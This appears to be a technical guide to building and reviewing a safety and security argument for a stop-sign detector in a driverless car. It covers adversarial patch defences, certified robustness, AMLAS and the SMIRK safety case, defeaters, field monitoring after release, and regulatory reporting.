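If recall under attack is too low, the team can retrain the network or add a defence. Wu and colleagues compared several defences on stop-sign images with a digitally added patch. The normal recall in the table covers all 80 kinds of object in a public dataset, so it can be compared across rows but not with the column for attacked signs.

| Defence | Recall on normal images | Attacked stop signs found | Computing time |
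|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 27.2% | 1 |
| Smooth areas with strong contrasts | 43.6% | 47.9% | 1.1 |
| Find patches and remove them | 51.3% | 27.2% | 5.6 |
| Mask half the image at a time | 52.0% | 34.9% | 96.6 |
| Train on attacked stop signs | 50.3% | 81.0% | 1 |
| AdROD, always on | 50.8% | 80.5% | 13.1 |

Training on attacked stop signs adds no computing time, but it lowers normal recall by 1.2 percentage points. A detector that only just meets its 95% recall target would then fall below it. The same retrained network found only 39% to 50% of attacked cars, so the protection doesn't extend reliably beyond stop signs.

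AdROD, the researchers' own defence, runs ten randomly varied versions of the detector on every frame, because a patch that fools one version may not fool the rest. It found 71% to 75% of the attacked cars. On the kind of computer used in vehicles, it processes 5.4 frames a second, which would leave the stop-sign car about 16 usable frames per approach instead of 30. Another mode needs less computation because it runs a single detector and starts the others only when a tracked sign vanishes abruptly for three frames. In simulation, this mode missed no stops at speeds up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h, because the car had too few frames to start tracking the sign.

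How well AdROD protected detection depended heavily on the camera. In the researchers' own outdoor test, AdROD in its permanent mode detected the sign in 97.5% of frames. In recordings from an independent security challenge, where a wide-angle camera made the sign smaller, it detected the sign in only 69% to 78% of frames.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, show that a defence can introduce errors that the undefended model did not make. They retrained the model in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on a mixture of attacks. Under the strongest attack, its average error in the distance to the car ahead fell from 34 metres to 6 at close range. But when the image contained only random noise, its average error for cars 60 to 80 metres away rose from 14 centimetres to 43 metres. They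 also retrained a stop-sign detector on sticker attacks, and its recall on noisy images fell from 63% to 55%. Repairing each image with a generative model raised recall to 90% or more under every attack they tried, but took one to two seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds.

Averages over many attacks are misleading here as well, since an attacker will use the patch that works best. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against 94 types of patch on pedestrian detectors. Without a defence, average precision under attack was 31%. The best defence raised it to 77% when averaged over the patches and 56% in the worst case. Another raised it to 57% when averaged over the patches, but only 6% in the worst case. The defence that located patches best was not the one that best preserved pedestrian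 detection, so a supplier's figure for patches found cannot replace a measurement of recall.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can design the patch to get past it. Zheng and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, although defences with complex or random elements held up relatively well. Some evaluations leave out adaptive attackers. *AD²* (2026), which presents a detector for manipulated camera signals, assumes that the attacker doesn't know the detector is there, so its result can support only a claim about attackers who are unaware of it.

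Wu and colleagues tested adaptive attackers, who knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers it would draw. The most effective of these attacks reduced the share of attacked stop signs that AdROD detected from 80.5% to 74.3%. Attackers who also tried to defeat its rule for choosing between the ten detectors were less successful, because the two aims conflicted. These results are encouraging, but the same people designed both the defence and the attacks, and an independent tester might have found a stronger attack.

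Reviewers can check for a weak attack by comparing it with random noise, because an attack that does less harm than noise is little evidence about the defence. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, random noise reduced the stop-sign detector's recall to 63%, while a supposedly much stronger computed attack left it at 89%. Unless the noise was far more intense, the computed attack can't have been well tuned to this detector.

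Even a good attack test may miss a more effective patch, so it gives only an upper limit on worst-case recall, and a lower limit requires a proof.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences supply such proofs for individual images. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), the half-image masking in the table above, draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blacks out each side of each line in turn, producing 120 partly masked copies. If a copy hides the whole patch and the detector still finds the object in what remains, nothing printed on the patch can prevent that detection. To certify an object, a program checks that such a copy exists for every permitted position of the patch. Certified recall is the share of all objects that pass.

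Certified recall depends on where the patch may be. In a test with a square patch covering 1% of the image, a detector that normally finds 80% of objects had a certified recall of 59% with the patch far from the object, 47% with it close by and 18% with it on the object. Someone attacking a stop sign will naturally put the patch on the sign, where any half-image that hides the patch also hides much of the sign. A second detector reached 22.5% with the patch on the object. In a small trial with two patches of half the size, certified recall fell to 5%.

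Measuring the patch as a share of the image makes little sense for distant signs. If the stop-sign car's camera delivers 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 1% of the image is a square of 144 by 144 pixels. The sign is 20 pixels wide at 80 metres and does not reach 144 until the car is 11 metres away. At any greater distance the permitted patch could cover the whole sign, and no detector could earn a certificate. The team would have to define the patch as a share of the sign instead. The proof also guarantees only that a correctly labelled box touches some part of the object, which does not show that the component locates the sign to within 1.2 metres.

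*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used images already cropped to a sign. The patch covered 2.4% of the image, equivalent to a sticker about 12 centimetres wide on a 75-centimetre sign that fills the frame. The study used PatchCleanser, an existing defence that masks small squares and certifies an image if the network gives the right answer for all 666 masks and pairs of masks. With an ordinary network, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of images. A single mask can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

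Training the network on masked images raised the certified share to 60.0%, but normal accuracy fell from 99.2% for the ordinary network without a defence to 93.7% for the new one with it. Against one computed patch per image, the defended network classified 85.7% of the images correctly. Accuracy on these 2,000 test images against the best possible patch of this size must therefore lie between 60.0% and 85.7%. All the patches were digital, and the certificate covers only classifying a sign that something else has already detected.

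Guarantees also weaken quickly as the patch grows. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which certifies networks that name several objects in one image, reports fairly strong guarantees for patches up to 2% of the image, weaker ones from 8% and almost none at 32%. *CertMask* (2025) leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, so a certificate for single images does not yet establish how often the car will stop.

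The car also cannot use these certificates as an alarm. Testers compute them on clean images, for which they know the right answer, and the proof then covers every patched version. On the road, a car under attack has only the patched version. In the tests reported in *MRCert* (2026), PatchCleanser could not certify any of the images on which a small patch had already fooled the network.

### Wording the claim

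"Robust against adversarial patches" is not a claim that anybody can test. A usable one has blanks for everything that changed the results above:

*In [conditions] and at [speeds], [component version and settings] with [camera] detects the sign in time to stop on at least [share] of approaches to stop signs carrying [alteration], using the strongest example that [attacker] produced with [knowledge and effort]. Confidence: [level]. Not covered: [exclusions].*

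For the stop-sign car, the claim could read as follows, with invented figures. Version 4 of the detector, with a threshold of 0.5 and the production camera, detects an attacked stop sign in time for the car to stop on at least 90% of approaches, at a 95% confidence level. The attack is one flat printed patch that covers up to 10% of the sign, and it is the strongest patch that two outside experts produced in a month with full knowledge of the network and its defences. The claim applies by day, in dry weather and at up to 50 km/h.

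The phrase "the strongest example that" matters because the 95% describes only the variation between approaches. It does not mean there is a 5% chance that somebody will design a better patch, and no number of test drives would establish that chance. With a certified defence, the team could instead write "any patch of this size", but only for the certified share of images.

The exclusions should list attacks that a reader might otherwise assume are included. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe mirrors that reflect sunlight onto a sign, flickering lamps that leave stripes in the camera image but are invisible to people, and reflective patches that work only when lit by a car's headlights. No daytime test would reveal the patches' effect. False signs need a separate claim, with a limit on how often the car brakes for one.

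### A test plan for the claim

The plan has to produce evidence for each blank, and the team should fix it before anyone designs a patch.

1. Define a failure. Here it is an approach on which the component does not deliver enough detections before the braking point.
2. Drive past the same signs without a patch, and with a plain sticker of the same size in the same place. If the plain sticker does as much harm as the computed patch, the trouble is that part of the sign is covered, and the case belongs with ordinary occlusion.
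3. Have people who did not build the defence design the patches, and confirm that each patch hides the sign from the undefended network. If it doesn't, the defended network's success proves nothing.
4. Give the designers the defence and let them adapt to it for the agreed month. Choose the strongest patch using one set of recordings, and keep those recordings out of the final result.
5. Drive the production car towards different signs carrying that patch, on several days and over the whole range of speeds. Record the result for each frame and for the whole approach.
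6. Repeat the last three steps with false signs.

Under the zero-miss formula, 29 approaches without a miss support a claim of 90% recall. A test plan that allows one miss needs 46 approaches. Three drives without a miss, the number Wang and colleagues could manage for each combination, would support a claim of only 37%. Showing that the car stays within its normal limit of 0.5% missed signs even under attack would take 598 approaches without a miss.

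If the car fails on one of the 29 approaches, the team can't simply extend the test to 46. It can claim a lower share, about 85% for one failure in 29, or improve the detector and start again. If it improves the detector, the outside experts need another month to design a new patch, because the one that was strongest against the old network may not be strongest against the new one.

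## Assembling safety and security evidence into one argument

If outside experts find a patch that hides stop signs from the perception network, the supplier will probably retrain the network. The earlier recall test then no longer applies, because it measured the old network, and training against patches may have lowered recall on ordinary signs. If the safety and security teams keep separate files, both files can be correct but describe different networks. In a single argument, a reviewer can see that both results have to come from the same network.

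### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building an assurance argument around a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. Each stage has a template in Goal Structuring Notation, which the team fills in with its own claims and documents. The paper's worked example is the stop-sign detector that Hawkins also used for BSI.

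| Stage | Claim the team must support | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the car, the ODD and the component |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements for the model capture the intent of those for the component | Expert review, or simulated driving with a model that meets them |
| 3. Data | The data for training and testing are sufficient | Checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
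| 4. Learning | The team developed the model appropriately, and it passes the internal tests | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that nobody used in development | Independent tests, and proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements once it is installed in the car | Tests on the car's own computer, and plans for monitoring |

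The scoping claim is at the top of the argument, and the other five claims support it. It is attached to an assumption that the vehicle's safety engineers identified the right requirements. If they forgot about stop signs held by road workers, the team can complete all six stages without noticing the omission.

In the learning stage, several candidate models may meet the requirements. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting missed signs against false detections and choosing a model that no other candidate beats on both. The team must then judge whether a missed sign or a false detection is worse for this car, and record the reasons. The team must also justify any shortcuts in the log. In the example, the developers start from a network trained for a self-driving truck because they consider the driving scenes similar.

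The car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one used for training, and its compiler rounds the network's weights, so the team repeats the verification on the car's hardware. At this point Paterson and colleagues return to the original requirements on detected signs, false detections and position.

AMLAS helps a team avoid missing steps, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The data claim, for example, requires only that the data be "sufficient". The open questions Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise metrics for the requirements and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that the evidence takes a lot of work to produce and that teams have few tools to automate it. None of the six claims mentions an attacker,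 so the team has to add security claims itself.

### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can inspect

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one, published with the code and the images. SMIRK is a demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians, built by a group of Swedish companies and researchers, and its safety case follows all six stages of AMLAS. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, where the car drives on country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

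When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a pedestrian-detection network. If the network finds a pedestrian, an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the image and then tries to rebuild it. A poor copy suggests that the object is unfamiliar, and the software then rejects the detection. If the detection also passes a final check against simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, the car brakes with full force. The monitor is meant to prevent phantom braking, so it can only remove detections.

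The main requirements for the component are:

- it finds 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres;
- it misses no more than 7% within 50 metres;
- it produces false detections in at most 0.1% of images;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it misses the pedestrian in at most one frame.

The last requirement limits consecutive misses, which per-frame recall does not. The 93% figure would be far too low for a driverless car. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, but nobody in the stop-sign car can brake.

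Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The recall figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| Pedestrians in the test images | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All, within 80 metres | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Woman | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Male road worker | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Partly outside the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |

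Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements don't apply. Borg and colleagues report 94.4% rather than 98.0% for all pedestrians within 80 metres because they divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian.

Within 80 metres, the monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23; without it, they would have exceeded the component's limit. But it raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The road worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably treated his working clothes as unfamiliar. The published log of known errors lists children and partly hidden pedestrians but not road workers. SMIRK never reconsiders an object that the monitor has rejected, so a single rejected frame could prevent braking for the whole encounter. This did not happen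 in any of the four scripted driving scenarios with the road worker.

The requirement on consecutive misses has a more serious problem. With the monitor, the component missed the pedestrian at least twice in 2.3% of the five-frame sequences. Borg and colleagues record this as a pass because their results table allows 3%, but the threshold in the written requirement is 99%, which allows only 1%, so the component fails it. The detector alone would have passed with 0.13%. On the developers' internal test images, the rate with the monitor was only 0.24%, so the failure appeared only in the independent test.

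Finally, the team tested the whole system in 25 driving scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25, but still hit the pedestrian in two where the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres from the car. It also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with random variations of up to 10%. Even if these 50 runs were a random sample of real encounters, they would only support a claim that SMIRK brakes in at least 94% of cases.

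The SMIRK paper discusses the limits of its simulation. Apart from moving clouds, the scenes hardly vary, and nothing appears in them unless a script puts it there. The test for phantom braking therefore uses cubes, pyramids and other simple shapes, but no dogs or advertising boards. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The monitor was unreliable within 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range. The safety case does not cover attacks, and the paper warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

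The test is also smaller than its 208,884 images suggest, because all the pedestrians in them are copies of three figures. It therefore provides little evidence about how the detector handles the variety of real people. Still, readers can find these weaknesses only because the team published everything.

### One analysis for hazards and threats

SMIRK's designers started from a hazard analysis, which does not cover attackers. In April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues proposed combining hazard analysis with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434. Both analyses start from the same description of the perception system. The hazard analysis rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability and ends with a safety goal. The threat analysis rates each threat by impact and feasibility and ends with a decision on how to treat the risk. Pavlitska and colleagues applied the combined analysis to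 five general weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation and a lack of robustness.

Their row on robustness covers deceptive stickers. On the safety side, the hazard is that a manipulated input causes a misclassification and then a crash. They give it the worst controllability class because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. The resulting safety goal is a perception model that is robust against adversarial manipulation. On the security side, the asset is the list of detected objects, and the property to protect is its integrity. In the threat scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, and the risk as high. They list physical robustness and adversarial training as treatments.

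The row fits the stop-sign car if the sticker is on a sign instead of a vehicle. It also keeps such stickers in the threat analysis because it includes the list of detected objects as an asset, as well as the camera images.

Combining the analyses can also change priorities. Pavlitska and colleagues consider implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem, because an attacker can cause them deliberately.

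However, the analysis does not give a recall figure. The ratings are qualitative, and the authors acknowledge basing them on their own judgement, without incident data or an expert panel. The safety goal is also too general for a tester to check. The joint analysis is therefore most useful for deciding which claims the argument needs.

### The stop-sign argument in seven claims

For the stop-sign car, the top claim could be that the perception component's errors do not expose anyone to unreasonable risk within the ODD. Seven claims support it, using the invented figures from earlier.

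1. The target is strict enough. If the component fails on at most 0.5% of approaches, the car misses no more than one sign per 1,000 miles. The support is a calculation. It needs product evidence about how long runs of misses last, and process evidence that competent people reviewed the assumptions about traffic and braking. It draws on ISO 21448 for the acceptance criterion and on ISO/PAS 8800 for the requirements on the model.
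2. The component meets the target in the ODD. It completed 598 approaches to different signs without a failure, in a mix of conditions that matches the car's expected use, and it has separate results for day, dusk and night. This is product evidence, and it draws on ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.
3. The evidence is trustworthy. Nobody trained or tuned the network on the test signs, the labels are correct, and the evaluation script counted every image. The support is mostly process evidence, such as access logs and labelling records, and it draws on ISO/PAS 8800.
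4. The car runs the component that passed the test. The checksums of the model and its settings match those in the test report, and the car accepts only signed updates. The checksums are product evidence and the build records are process evidence. ISO 26262 applies to the ordinary code, including the confidence threshold, and ISO/SAE 21434 to the updates.
5. The component receives what the camera recorded. Tests show that the computer notices a faulty connection and rejects altered images. The test results are product evidence, while the threat analysis that identified the possible routes is process evidence. ISO 26262 covers the faults and ISO/SAE 21434 the manipulation.
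6. The component withstands a named attacker to a stated degree. It detects the sign in time on at least 90% of approaches, by day and in dry weather, with the strongest patch that two outside experts produced in a month with full knowledge of the network. The 29 approaches without a miss are product evidence, and the records of the experts' skills and independence are process evidence. ISO/SAE 21434 leads the team to the threat, but the team has to design the test itself.
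7. The rest of the car handles the remaining misses. Testers suppress detections on purpose and check that the car still stops, for example because the map shows a stop sign. This is product evidence about the encompassing system, not the component. It draws on ISO 21448 and, for faults in the backup functions, on ISO 26262.

The argument should connect the claim that the target is right to the claim that the component meets it, because meeting a wrong target is not evidence of safety. The test result applies to cars on the road if the evidence is trustworthy, the cars run the same model that was tested, and their inputs are intact. If the supplier changes the model after the test, the team has to repeat both the ordinary test and the test with patches.

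Keeping robustness separate prevents the team from underestimating the risk of attacks by averaging it with ordinary misses. Suppose the map lists 98% of stop signs. If ordinary misses are equally likely at mapped and unmapped signs, the car misses an unmapped sign on only 0.01% of approaches (0.5% × 2%). This multiplication doesn't work for patches, because an attacker can choose a temporary sign that isn't on the map. The car may drive past that sign on up to 10% of approaches.

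The team must also avoid counting the map's benefit twice. If they calculated the 0.5% figure by assuming that the map catches some of the misses, they can't cite the map again to justify a component that misses more.

There is no accepted way to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. If an assessor were 95% sure of each of the seven claims and the doubts were independent, the probability that all seven were true would be only about 70%. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, describe calculating combined confidence as a research topic. In many situations, they expect assessors to judge qualitatively whether significant doubts remain.

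### Writing down the doubts

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which the night test of the stop-sign detector can illustrate. The claim is that the detector's recall at night is at least 95%, and the evidence is a report that it found signs in 2,910 of 3,000 frames.

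- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, a test car may have missed every stop sign on one unlit road.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The labellers may have overlooked small, dark signs that the detector missed too.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that the claim follows from it. All the frames may come from streets with lamps, while the ODD includes unlit roads.

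Bloomfield and Rushby set out an approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that centers on defeaters, which are reasons why a system might not be safe. Safety case developers naturally look for evidence that the system is safe, but Assurance 2.0 also requires them to search systematically for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes this search as a way to reduce confirmation bias. One method is to write a counter-case, which argues as convincingly as possible that the safety claim is false.

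The approach also limits authors to five types of argument step. Each step has a side claim that explains why the step is valid, and this claim needs its own support.

| Type of step | Stop-sign example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: make a vague claim precise | "Rarely misses a sign" becomes "fails on at most 0.5% of approaches" | The limit expresses what the vehicle needs |
| Substitution: replace a claim with an equivalent one | The three requirements become a mean average precision of 0.90 | Any detector that reaches 0.90 meets all three |
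| Decomposition: split a claim into parts | Recall in the ODD becomes recall by day, at dusk and at night | The parts cover the whole ODD |
| Calculation: work out a value | The chance of missing a sign in all 30 frames is 0.05³⁰ | Misses in different frames are independent |
| Evidence incorporation: attach a result to a claim | 2,910 of 3,000 frames support the claim about recall at night | The frames represent night driving in the ODD |

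Every side claim in the table can be challenged, and the earlier examples showed that those for substitution and calculation are false. In an ordinary diagram, an author could draw both steps as simple arrows, and a reader might not question them.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the top claim remains unsupported until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. To refute the doubt about unlit roads, the supplier could test the detector on them. It could also narrow the claim by removing unlit roads from the ODD, so that the doubt no longer applies. Accepting the doubt would be hard to defend, because a car that misses signs on unlit roads could kill someone.

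*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for including or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind that decision and how severely the defeater could damage the argument. Suppose the supplier dismisses the doubt about unlit roads because headlights illuminate the signs well enough. The record should state which headlights the supplier assumed, so that somebody reopens the question if the carmaker changes them.

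The paper also warns against "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A team can make its argument look well tested by listing forty weak objections and refuting them all. A reviewer should therefore ignore the number of defeaters and check whether the most damaging ones are there. *CoDefeater* (2024) explored, in two case studies, using a language model to suggest defeaters. Those lists need the same check, because a model can produce weak objections as easily as ones the team has overlooked.

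A reviewer can write down a few serious defeaters for each claim before reading the team's own list. If the list lacks one of them, the reviewer asks the team to resolve it. For each defeater that the team has dismissed, the reviewer checks whether the reason given is a test result, an analysis or only an opinion. The reviewer should also consider the residual doubts together, because several small ones may have the same cause. A dirty camera lens, for instance, could affect the tests by day, at dusk and at night.

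### Defects a reviewer should look for

It is easy to mistake a compliance certificate for evidence of performance. An approval under UN Regulation No. 155 shows that a competent authority accepted how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity risks, so it does not support a claim such as "the detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames". A reviewer can catch this mistake by covering up the claim and asking what the document proves on its own.

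The table lists other defects that the reviewer can find in the documents without running a test.

| Defect | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The pass limit differs from the requirement | The requirement allows 1% and the results table 3%, as in SMIRK |
| The test counts similar frames as independent | The report gives thousands of frames but no number of signs or approaches |
| An average hides a weak condition | There is one recall figure for the whole ODD and none for night or fog |
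| The developers tuned the detector on the test set | The threshold or the model is newer than the first test on those images |
| The tested and installed versions differ | The report names the training software but not the car's computer, or gives no checksum |
| The robustness claim names no attacker | The text says "robust against patches" without a patch size, level of knowledge or amount of effort |
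| A safeguard solves one problem and causes another | The report gives false detections with the monitor but recall without it |
| Nobody has taken on a task | The component's file leaves hidden signs to the vehicle, but the vehicle's file never mentions them |
| The argument comes from another project | The claims mention sensors or roads that this car doesn't have |

The last defect is a risk with any template. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) notes that most studies of argument patterns emphasise reuse, which can save effort and improve quality. But Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

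Some defects can be fixed without new tests. If a report covers only lit streets, the team can limit the claim to lit streets, as long as the car then stays off unlit ones. But the team must not change a requirement merely to match the result. If SMIRK's developers wanted to keep the 3% limit, they would have to show that a car that misses a pedestrian twice within half a second in 3% of sequences still brakes in time. Otherwise they would have to improve the monitor, for example by training it on images of road workers, and test it again with figures it has never seen.

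## Keeping the argument valid after release

Before release, testers know where the stop signs are because people have labelled the images. On the road there are no labels, and a missed sign usually leaves no record. The network returns no box, so the log looks the same as on a street without signs. If the junction is empty, the car drives through without incident. Engineers can check false detections later because each one leaves a box in the log, but to measure recall they also have to count the signs that the component never reported.

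### Looking for misses without labels

Crashes are too rare to serve as a measure. In the running example, a car that misses 0.5% of signs causes one injury crash per 10 million miles, so a fleet that drives 5 million miles a year would average half a crash a year. If an update doubled the miss rate, the average would rise to one crash a year, but there would still be a 37% chance of a year with no crashes.

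Teams therefore have to rely on substitutes, each with its own bias.

| Source | What it can estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection by the same camera | Signs found only after the braking point | Leaves out signs that the camera never finds |
| A second sensor, such as a laser scanner | The camera's miss rate among signs that the scanner finds | Too low if both sensors fail on the same signs, too high if the scanner reports phantoms |
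| A map of stop signs | Misses at mapped signs | Leaves out temporary signs and counts removed signs as misses |
| Intervention by a safety driver | Misses that a person notices | Drivers overlook signs too, or brake before the car has had its chance |
| Relabelling stored images | Recall on the images that the car stored | Depends on why the car stored them; a larger network used for labelling may make the same mistakes |

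The driverless car in the example has no safety driver, so interventions are available only from test drives.

Relabelling works well only if the choice of images doesn't depend on the detector. If the car uploads only frames in which the network was unsure, for instance with a score between 0.3 and 0.5, many missed signs never reach the labellers. Saving clips at random moments avoids this, but most clips won't contain a sign. With 200 signs per 1,000 miles, the car is within 80 metres of a sign ahead for about 1% of the distance it drives, so labellers would have to go through about 60,000 clips to see the 598 approaches that the zero-miss test requires.

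### Two sensors and the signs that neither finds

A second sensor is cheaper. Suppose the car also has a laser scanner with its own sign detector, and the team compares the records from both sensors after several months.

| | Scanner finds the sign | Scanner misses the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Camera finds the sign | 8,928 | 992 |
| Camera misses the sign | 27 | unknown |

The scanner found 8,955 signs, and the camera missed 27 of them, or 0.30%. If the two sensors fail independently, the camera has the same miss rate on the signs that the scanner missed. The unknown number is then

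992 × 27 / 8,928 = 3.

The estimate is therefore 9,950 signs in total, of which the camera missed 30, or about 0.3%. This is within the limit of 0.5%. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake from two catches.

Now suppose the car passed 10,000 signs, and the other 50 stood behind foliage that blocked both sensors. The camera missed 80 signs, or 0.8%, which exceeds the car's limit. The three known numbers in the table are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them could reveal the 50 signs.

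False detections by the scanner make the camera's miss rate look too high. If the scanner also mistook 20 advertising boards for stop signs, the camera would appear to have missed 47 of 8,975 signs, or 0.52%. People can correct this by looking at the 47 images, but they can't correct for the foliage that way because neither sensor flagged those places. If both sensors do worse in fog, separate estimates for fog and clear weather help, but only because the car can record the weather. A map would reveal some of the hidden permanent signs.

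Field data can therefore disprove a recall claim more easily than support it. If the team confirmed 63 or more misses in 10,000 independent approaches, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the car's miss rate exceeds the 0.5% limit, even if it overlooked other misses. A low count is weaker evidence that the car meets the limit, because the sensors may share a blind spot that leaves some misses undetected.

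### What manufacturers have to report

The UN regulations adopted in June 2026 extend the manufacturer's duties beyond approval. As Sidley describes the draft, manufacturers need processes to monitor the driving system, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. They must use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis. The vehicle must also store safety-related data in a standard format, protect it against manipulation and allow others to retrieve it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must report both "critical" and "significant" occurrences.

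The draft guidance of May 2026 contains report templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulations base reporting thresholds on the triggers of the event data recorder, which saves data around a crash. A car that drives past a stop sign at an empty junction would not trigger the recorder.

A missed sign could still count as a performance issue. SAE, an association of vehicle engineers, proposed that the guidance treat a performance issue as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that. This makes sense for a single missed sign, but the manufacturer can't tell from its logs how often misses happen, and a manufacturer that searches less thoroughly will find fewer misses to report.

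In October 2026 the European Commission presented possible safety performance indicators to the drafting group. Some count crashes and injuries, while others count warning signs such as near misses. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the research used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Time to collision reached 0.832. Neither indicator would detect a car running a stop sign with no other vehicle nearby. That requires an additional indicator, such as how often the car crosses a mapped stop line without stopping.

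*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* sets a more ambitious goal for monitoring, which is to give an early warning whenever the car responds differently from the system that passed the assessment before release. However, in April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described the assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

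The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires reports of the most severe crashes within five days and of less severe ones monthly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains why these reports help spot incidents but can't show which system is safer. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe the same crash, and a company that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, also calls for a consistent way to adjust for exposure.

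*In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, TRL's proposal for Britain, would require companies to immediately report any collision that injures someone and any event that invalidates the "VSC/DSC", which apparently refers to the safety cases. If a car missed every stop sign on one unlit road, the company would then have to report it to the regulator even if nobody had been hurt.

### Chains and gates

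In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into collisions between Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in American cities, and chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo released corrected software that November. In May 2025 it filed safety recall 25E-034 with NHTSA, covering 1,212 vehicles whose earlier software could let them drive into such barriers. (A safety recall is the legal procedure for correcting defective vehicles and is unrelated to recall as a measure of detector performance.)

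A chain across the entrance to a car park covers few pixels in a camera image and reflects few laser pulses, so the camera and lidar could easily both miss it. If a car hits the chain, the collision alone doesn't show whether the perception software missed it or the planner misjudged it. The team has to find out, because a perception error undermines the claim about the component, while a planning error undermines the claim about the rest of the car.

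Waymo and NHTSA could learn of these errors because they caused collisions. Missing a stop sign usually doesn't cause one, so the same weakness could persist for much longer.

### What retraining does to earlier evidence

Suppose field data show that the stop-sign detector often fails when the sun is low behind the sign. The supplier adds images taken in these conditions to the training data, retrains the network and tests it again. The results below are hypothetical.

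| Condition | Share of driving | Recall, old version | Recall, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Dusk | 15% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| Night | 5% | 95.2% | 91.0% |
| Weighted average | | 95.9% | 97.4% |

Overall recall has improved by 1.5 percentage points, but the share of frames missed at night has nearly doubled, and the new version no longer meets the 95% target at night.

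The team can find such losses by running both versions on the same stored approaches and listing the signs that only the old version found. If the update fixes 30 approaches and breaks 10, the 10 may all involve one type of street lamp. Replaying recordings takes few resources, but they were made with the old version driving, so they can't show how the car would move with the new one.

How much the team must repeat depends on what it changed.

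| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Recall in every condition, whole approaches, false detections, position errors, and patches designed for the new network |
| New confidence threshold | The same tests, though most can use stored images |
| New computer or compiler | Comparison of outputs with the tested version, then recall tests if they differ |
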